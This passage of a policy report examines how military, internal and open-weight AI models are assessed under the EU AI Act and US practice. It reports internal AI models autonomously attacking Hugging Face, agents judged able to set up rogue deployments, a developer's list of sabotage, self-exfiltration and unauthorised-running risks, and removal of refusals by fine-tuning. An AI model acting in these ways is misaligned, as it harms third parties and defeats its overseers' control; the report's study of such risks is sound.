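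Nobody seems to have published a test of this with military data, though a defence laboratory could have run one in secret. The comparison experiment is somewhat reassuring, because military doctrine usually explains why an army uses force and what limits apply, which makes it more like the security class than like code with hidden flaws. Records of deception operations or interrogations might have a different effect. EdgeRunner 20B did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, but a model could do well on that test and still have acquired dangerous tendencies.

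To find out how military training changes a model, somebody would have to run the same tests before and after it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticises existing safety tests because they measure a model at a single point, which mixes up faults the model already had with faults that fine-tuning caused. An army that trains a model has both versions, but an outside assessor will often have only the original.

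### One third of the original computing

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify someone else's model become providers under EU law, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

EdgeRunner AI works for the American armed forces, which this rule doesn't reach, but a European company or army could train the same model in the same way. The published details are enough for an upper limit on the computing. The training program handled text in stretches of 4,096 tokens. If every one of the 1.6 million records filled a whole stretch, ten passes would come to about 66 billion tokens. With 20 billion weights, the rule of thumb for training compute then gives

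6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

The Commission's test for a general-purpose model starts at 10²³ operations. If gpt-oss-20b only just met it, one third of its training compute would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, and EdgeRunner's training would be less than a quarter of that. The true share is probably much smaller, because most question-and-answer pairs are far shorter than 4,096 tokens and gpt-oss-20b uses only some of its weights for each token. The developers also tried a single pass through the data, which matched the final model at medium effort within the margin of error, so roughly a tenth of the computing might have been enough.

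For more capable models, the threshold is even easier to stay under. If the rule of thumb holds for both rounds of training, the number of weights cancels out, and the modifier needs a third as many tokens as the original developer used to reach the threshold. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data is just large enough for the EU's stricter class. The modifier would have to train it on about 5.7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and EdgeRunner's 66 billion is just over 1 per cent of that. A modifier could get closer with reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own practice material and the amount of military text no longer limits the training.

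The rule makes sense as a way to spare a small firm that adapts a model for dentists, but it is a poor test of danger. A small amount of well-chosen training can change a model greatly, as it did with Toolformer.

Even when a modifier has duties under the European Commission's guidelines, they cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. This assumes that someone can separate what the modifier added from what was there before. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that it is hard to determine what a model has retained from pretraining after fine-tuning. If pretraining gave a model some of the chemistry needed for a dangerous capability and an army's training supplied the rest, the danger would come from the combination, and neither the original developer nor the army would have a clear duty to test for it.

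The one-third threshold doesn't apply when the original developer does the training, because the Commission treats the result as the same model however much computing the training used.

### Training on classified data

Language models on the Pentagon's secret networks can already read classified documents while answering questions, but the documents don't change their weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies train military versions of their models on such material. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in an accredited data centre, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. The Pentagon also intended to try unclassified data first, such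 as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* also describes the trained models as separate military versions. There has been no public report that the training has begun.

The plan builds on existing contracts. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes language in all four contracts about "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies could also receive benchmark data and briefings on military operations to guide their work.

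The Pentagon already uses adapted models widely for less secret tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*, reports on special versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls such models "military-tuned", which could mean that somebody trained them further or only changed their settings. They may be less capable in practice than the public versions. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil didn't allow staff to build agents, and that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems.

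Deeb and Roger found that unlearning leaves most of the information in a model's weights, so if the Pentagon trained a model on secret surveillance reports, it couldn't reliably remove them afterward. It would have to guard the whole model as closely as the most sensitive document in the training data. That would give it a strong reason to protect the weights against theft, probably a stronger one than any civilian law provides, but it would also exclude most of the people who might otherwise test the model.

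The company that built the original model knows it best, but few of its employees could examine the classified version. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks companies shouldn't judge their own models. Under the 2025 contracts, companies forecast the risks of their own technology for the Pentagon, which Khlaaf told The Intercept was a conflict of interest.

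The department itself does test what it buys. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), it approved the new ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing. But "security testing" can mean checking that a product won't leak the user's data, which is different from testing whether the model can design an attack.

Outsiders have little information about what happens when a model is trained further on military data. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) says the department has released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards against misuse. Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that when he ran the centre he felt he should tell the public about testing, leaving out sensitive details. He thought officials should have said more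 plainly that they would work with the four companies to understand how they test their models.

EdgeRunner AI keeps its military test questions private for national security reasons, but any member of the US armed forces or civil servant may ask to audit them and the methods behind the scores. A government scientist from another department could request an audit, for example. However, the audit covers only the tests that the company chose to run, and the company doesn't have to act on the findings.

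### When a military system enters civilian use

A model that an army has adapted may later go to the police, a hospital or a power company. Under the AI Act, a military system must comply with the Act once someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even briefly. Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, thinks this is too late. Ajanovic argues in Besliu (2026), *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed while doing so.

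This objection is strongest for privacy and bias. If an army trained a system on intercepted messages, or on data that treats everyone in a district as a possible threat, a civilian regulator would need the training records to find out. But a tester with access to the model can measure its dangerous capabilities without knowing how it learned them. Missing records still make testing harder, because a model may have a narrow skill that shows up only when someone asks the right question. A tester who doesn't know that the army trained the model on mine-laying, for example, may never ask about mines.

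A model with classified material in its weights is unlikely to move into civilian use, since the army couldn't safely release it. Systems built with unclassified data are more likely to. Besliu gives the example of EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The European Defence Fund pays for it, and the company leading it, Indra, also sells AI for civil infrastructure. Besliu doesn't report that Indra has moved anything from military to civilian use, but no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to systems from these projects after the projects end.

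Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, disputes that military AI is ungoverned. Defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that Gambula calls "de facto mandatory". This is a serious objection, because an army whose soldiers may die if a product fails has more reason than most customers to reject it. The army can also test the product with secret data under realistic conditions.

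The strength of the reply depends on what the tests are meant to check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, writing mainly about AI in weapons, found that current certification procedures come from those for conventional systems and offer little clarity on AI-specific standards. Certifiers ask whether a system does its job, such as whether a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in a forest can also recognise them in a desert. That question covers most of the danger from a conventional weapon such as a missile, which has no abilities its designers didn't plan, but a general-purpose model has many unplanned abilities. An army that certifies one to answer medics' questions may have excellent evidence about its medical answers and none about whether it can write exploits.

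Frank Slijper, of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, also says that military AI systems keep changing and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements. An army could monitor its own systems by adding tests for dangerous capabilities to its procurement rules and repeating the tests after each round of training. The AI Act's exemption allows this but does not require it.

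## Who assesses a model that its developer has not released?

An army that trains its own model can keep it away from outside testers, and a company can do much the same by using a model without selling it. A company may do this without trying to hide anything. Developers routinely have their own staff use a new model while they are still testing it, and many legal duties start only when someone outside the company gets access.

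### From first use to general release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at writing exploits, is a well-documented example of a developer assessing its own unreleased model. Early signs during training suggested that it would have very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

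| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Put an early version of Mythos Preview to work internally | Staff |
| 7 April | Announced Mythos Preview and published its assessments | Staff and a small number of partners |
| 9 June | Released a successor in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anyone (Fable 5); trusted partners (Mythos 5) |

In June, Anthropic released a new model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5 has extra filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model answers those requests. Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests. So the public got a model of roughly Mythos Preview's capability 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, with filters on its most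 dangerous skills.

By 7 April, Anthropic staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions research, coding, model training and security work, some of it without frequent human involvement. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not completely reliably. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it, and Anthropic used their results. The company's previous risk report, from February, had covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so for six weeks staff used the company's most capable model in their work without a published assessment of its risks.

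Using models internally before release wasn't a new practice. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's development work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart comparing the company's internal and public models. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and scores the models on AECI, an index Anthropic also uses to track its own progress.

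In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February to late September. On average, the best internal model was about 5 points ahead of the best public one, or 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable. These are Brinton's calculations, not METR's. The gap also varies a lot around that average, opening when staff get a new model and closing when the public does. And a few points on a general index could mean a small difference in most skills and a very large one in hacking.

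In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the news site Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But outsiders have seen some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years.

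OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did this, a law that applied only on release would cover their weaker models but not their strongest ones, which would stay unreleased because they were too dangerous to sell.

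### Harm without a release

A model's weights can be stolen before the developer has any customers. Unreleased weights may even be a better target than released ones, because some versions have no safeguards. During the training of Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic had a "helpful only" version without any. Filters that run outside the model don't protect stolen weights, so someone who copied the weights of Fable 5 without the filters would have Mythos 5. However, an unreleased model is usually on fewer computers than one installed for customers, which should make theft harder.

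An employee with access to an unguarded version could misuse it without having to steal it. Developers can vet their staff and record what they do, and a few thousand employees are much easier to monitor than the public. Misuse is therefore probably unlikely, but it would involve the most capable model available.

A model can also cause harm by doing something nobody asked for. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. The models were in internal testing, so no rule about customers or declared purposes would have protected Hugging Face.

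METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study, in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the companies' own agents could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without anyone's knowledge. It judged this plausible, though only on a minimal scale, and thought the agents might have both the means and a reason to try. The finding is cautious, but all these agents were working inside companies that employ many of the world's experts on controlling them.

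The remaining route is through later models. Developers use their models to write code, produce training data and do research for the next generation, so a fault in one model could spread to its successors. Anthropic's risk update considers six ways in which Mythos Preview's own actions might do serious damage:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, across the board
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
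- hiding weaknesses in code for future models to exploit
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and running independently
- running inside the company without authorisation

Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous long-term goals, but it acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to do most of these things. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The update does not cover honest mistakes by the model or deliberate misuse by people.

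Mythos Preview could have caused harm in any of these six ways while only Anthropic's staff were using it. Release creates new risks as well. When Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available in June, it added two more to the list: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act covers most internal deployment anyway.

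The argument is simplest for AI systems. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that put a system into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act would cover a company that builds a coding agent for its engineers in Europe. Article 2(1) also extends to systems used elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. Pistillo gives the example of a company running a research agent abroad and sharing its findings with European colleagues.

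General-purpose models are a harder case, because the Act covers them only once someone has placed them on the market, and its definition of them excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions before it can do much useful work, so nearly every serious internal use involves a system. So once engineers in the EU start using the company's coding agent, the model inside it would legally be on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models would apply.

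The same recital also contains the best objection. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could say that research on its next model is purely internal. That claim would be hard to defend if the model were writing much of the code for the next product, but the company could probably use it to sort invoices without triggering any duties. Pistillo mentions this passage only in a footnote and concedes that the Act's application to internal use remains an open question.

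Two research exclusions narrow the coverage further. One of them, Article 2(8), exempts work done before a model reaches the market. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending at the first internal deployment, so it would exempt a training run but not the months in which staff use the model afterwards. It isn't clear exactly which activities before that deployment are exempt.

An AI company might also say that a model it uses only to study AI falls under Article 2(6), the exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the exclusion is much narrower, partly because research must be the model's "sole purpose" and partly because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo compares the two kinds of research to those in the EU's law on chemicals, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product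 research can extend to full-scale production. On this analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Using a model to help the company's chips run more efficiently would be product research, and the Act would cover it.

The analogy is limited. No obvious quantity of AI corresponds to a tonne of a chemical, and as Pistillo admits, some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. A discovery made out of curiosity may also end up in a product the next year. A company that wanted to avoid the Act would therefore have plenty of room to argue that it doesn't apply.

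If employees in the EU could use an agent built on Mythos Preview from 24 February, then on Pistillo's reading the Act applied from that day. If only staff in America used the model and nobody in Europe used its output, the Act may not have applied until a European partner got access, if one did. Either way, the Commission could not enforce the duties until August.

A company that intends to sell its model has less room to avoid these duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models interprets the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks as covering the model's whole life, including development before it goes on the market. A planned release can therefore bring part of the period before release under the rules. If the company never intends to release the model, its duties depend on the disputed reading of Recital 97.

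California has been more direct. Its Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" (quoted in Pistillo) of their frontier models, even before release. But as passed, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer. A company could therefore have to assess a large, mediocre model but not a smaller one that was better at hacking. The law also leaves the assessment to the developer. The federal order that set up a secret cyber test lets developers request one during development but doesn't require it.

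### What an outside assessor saw

Some developers let outsiders assess their internal work without any law requiring it. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team had performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

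METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble the messier parts of research.

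If the central estimate is right, assessors have about half as much time to examine each increase in capability before the next one arrives. Internal use of a model therefore affects safety even if the model behaves perfectly.

The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from what the team published, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since a public account of how one company doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR says much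 of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

As part of the same work, METR assessed a chapter of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside opinion is useful on such questions because a company judging itself has an incentive to decide that it hasn't reached a threshold yet.

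In an earlier, harsher review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and said that accurate answers are hard to get from any such survey.

These reviews were useful, but they came late. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it was judging. By the time it criticised the February report in May, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for more than ten weeks. METR also had no power to make Anthropic do anything, such as delay a training run or restrict the use of a model. It could publish a disagreement, which may embarrass a company that cares about its reputation for safety. A developer with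 more to hide could decline to invite METR at all.

### Should duties begin with internal use?

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to agree, because the people harmed had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and a duty that began at release would have come too late for them.

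The usual reply is that early duties would burden research. Anderljung and colleagues raised this serious objection in 2023, even though they favoured some regulation of development. Researchers train many models that never become products, including small ones with deliberate faults that help them understand how larger models go wrong. If each needed approval, the paperwork might fall most heavily on people trying to make AI safer. Developers also have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a rule that forbade any use before an assessment would make the assessment impossible.

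A duty to assess a highly capable model could instead begin when its developer gives it to staff in general or lets it act on important internal systems. Most experiments would remain exempt. Anthropic's 24-hour review came at this point, which suggests that a pause before widespread use need not disrupt work much. But the company already knew the model and could start at once, while an outside assessor would need much longer. If METR had begun an 11-week study of Mythos Preview on 24 February, it would have finished five weeks after the limited release. Outside assessors would probably have to work inside the company continuously, or settle for a quick check first and a fuller one later.

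Brinton proposes a stricter rule, under which AI companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. This would let outsiders see what the companies were using and remove the advantage of keeping a strong model private. But it might also encourage companies to release dangerous models sooner, whereas a limited release would give software firms time to fix flaws in their software. Fable 5 suggests that a company could easily get around the rule by releasing a heavily filtered version to the public and giving its researchers the same weights without the filters.

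A rule that applied once a model was in widespread internal use would suit armies better than one that applied only once it was sold, since armies seldom sell their models. A legislature could still exempt armies, but it would have to do so openly, rather than leaving out their models because they were never sold.

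## What can an assessor still do once the weights are public?

A company that keeps a model to itself decides which outsiders may test it, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, look inside it, retrain it and report the results, whereas METR could publish only what its agreement with Anthropic allowed. But an assessor who finds a dangerous capability then can only warn people, because nobody can get the model back.

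### What publication changes

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI said that attackers could fine-tune these two open-weight models to bypass their refusals or to do harm, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require the developer to control access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Trained refusals remain in the published weights, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily.

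Anyone who has the weights also chooses what to use the model for. A licence can forbid some uses, but Meta's ban on military use did not stop researchers linked to China's army from building on Llama.

Some people publish their modified versions of the model, and assessors can test those too. They can't test versions that people keep private, and usually won't know they exist. So an assessment can affect who gets the capability only if it comes before the weights are published. After that, assessors can still tell software companies and hospitals what to prepare for.

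Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offered both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service first and scheduled the release of the weights for 11 or 12 days later. This practice helps a little, because outsiders can test the model while the company can still change its mind about releasing the weights.

### The government test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and updated it in August.

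One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

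The other test was "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A criminal would therefore choose between a weaker model that helps and stronger ones that often refuse, so the gap in usable skill may be much smaller than the gap in scores.

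UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not test its abilities in biology. They tested the model as Moonshot offered it, so their results don't show what it could do after further training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

That last limitation soon mattered. In October, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking and was Kimi K3 with more post-training. People who downloaded Kimi K3 in July therefore already had the starting point for it. Few of them could have afforded the extra training or known how to do it, but a government might.

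The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and AISI published independent test results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, a June model that Anthropic had offered only to trusted partners. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, one of the networks had real-time antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and a successful attack cost about $42.

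Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an online interface, so the results should hold for the published weights but do not show what further training could add. The weights had been available to download for 34 days when the results appeared.

### Testing for the worst case before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out what an attacker might turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They did what an attacker would do with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

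The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology they gave it a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, although it scored one point higher on one biology test. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory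 protocols. On a separate set of biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

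The researchers did not try to train the model to improve AI systems, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought it was far from the High level and that modest fine-tuning wouldn't get it there. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. This erred on the side of caution, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They studied only the larger of the two gpt-oss models, in a nearly finished version.

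A more basic limit is that the tests used the best training methods OpenAI had in August 2025. The published weights will stay the same while training methods improve, so the model may now be capable of more than the tests found. A state could also spend more than the attacker the tests assumed.

The decision to release remained OpenAI's. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and outside experts commented on the method. OpenAI published the experts' recommendations, including those it had not adopted. Most developers are less open than this, but the experts had no power to delay the release.

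### How long does an assessment last?

Open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones. The size of the gap depends on the test and the dates used to measure it. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the gap in hacking ability was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from brief tasks and the longer one from attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for hacking and for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on a general index.

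| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days |

By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out. AISI's December tests imply a gap of about five months in hacking, measured from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held.

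All these estimates start from the release of the closed model. From 24 February, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos Preview, Anthropic had this capability for more than eight months before everyone else could download a model with it.

The lag limits how long an assessment of a closed model remains useful. Suppose an assessor accepts a model because its filters work and only vetted partners can use it without them. The filters may keep working for years, but after roughly half a year someone else will probably have published a model with similar skills and no effective filters. The assessment of the first model would still be correct, but people could learn much less from it about the danger they face.

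AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but it may not be enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Delivering the fixes faster would help, but better advance warning won't help much.

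### What the EU asks of open models

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some obligations. A developer qualifies if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

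None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, so its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. According to Recital 112 of the Act, the Commission should hear about such models early, especially if the developer plans to release them as open source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to implement after release.

Some of the duties are poorly suited to models with published weights. Protecting a model against theft is pointless once anyone can download it, and a developer can hardly report an accident that happens on a stranger's private computer. The duty to assess the model before release still makes sense, and it is the most important one for open models.

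Whether it applies depends on the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, unless the Commission designates the model. OpenAI's model card says the training run for the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most often used for training. That gives an upper limit of

2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

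Real training runs are much slower than this. On these figures, gpt-oss was below the threshold, and the AI Act would not have required the worst-case tests that OpenAI chose to run.

The lenient terms also depend on the licence. For example, the Commission does not accept a licence that forbids commercial use. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so whether the model qualifies for those terms would depend on the licence's details. In the United States, the voluntary government review of advanced models did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

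### The case for publishing

Much of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities comes from open weights. Deeb and Roger needed a model they could retrain to show that unlearning leaves information behind, and AISI has a team whose work depends on access to weights. A developer that sells access to a closed model can change or withdraw it, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment a year later.

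Open models also help people defend themselves. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, the platform used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both seem right about different defenders, since most hospitals don't have engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, as Hugging Face does.

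The other benefit is independence from a few large firms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Those models are small, and nobody considers them dangerous. But a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers, or a country that doesn't want to depend on an American supplier, also has good reason to want a strong open model.

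### Does added risk answer the argument?

People who favour publication often say that assessors should measure only the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea, usually called marginal risk, into a method. An assessor specifies the threat, then estimates the risk and the strength of defences without open models. They then look for evidence of what the release adds, assess how hard that addition would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties. Applying the method in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from open models that find software flaws, but considerable added risk from models that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

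The invented example with a theft row shows how much difference this can make. Theft contributed only 4 million euros a year because its yearly chance was 1 per cent. If the developer publishes the weights, the would-be thief gets them for certain. With the same chance of misuse and the same harm as before, the contribution becomes

1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 400

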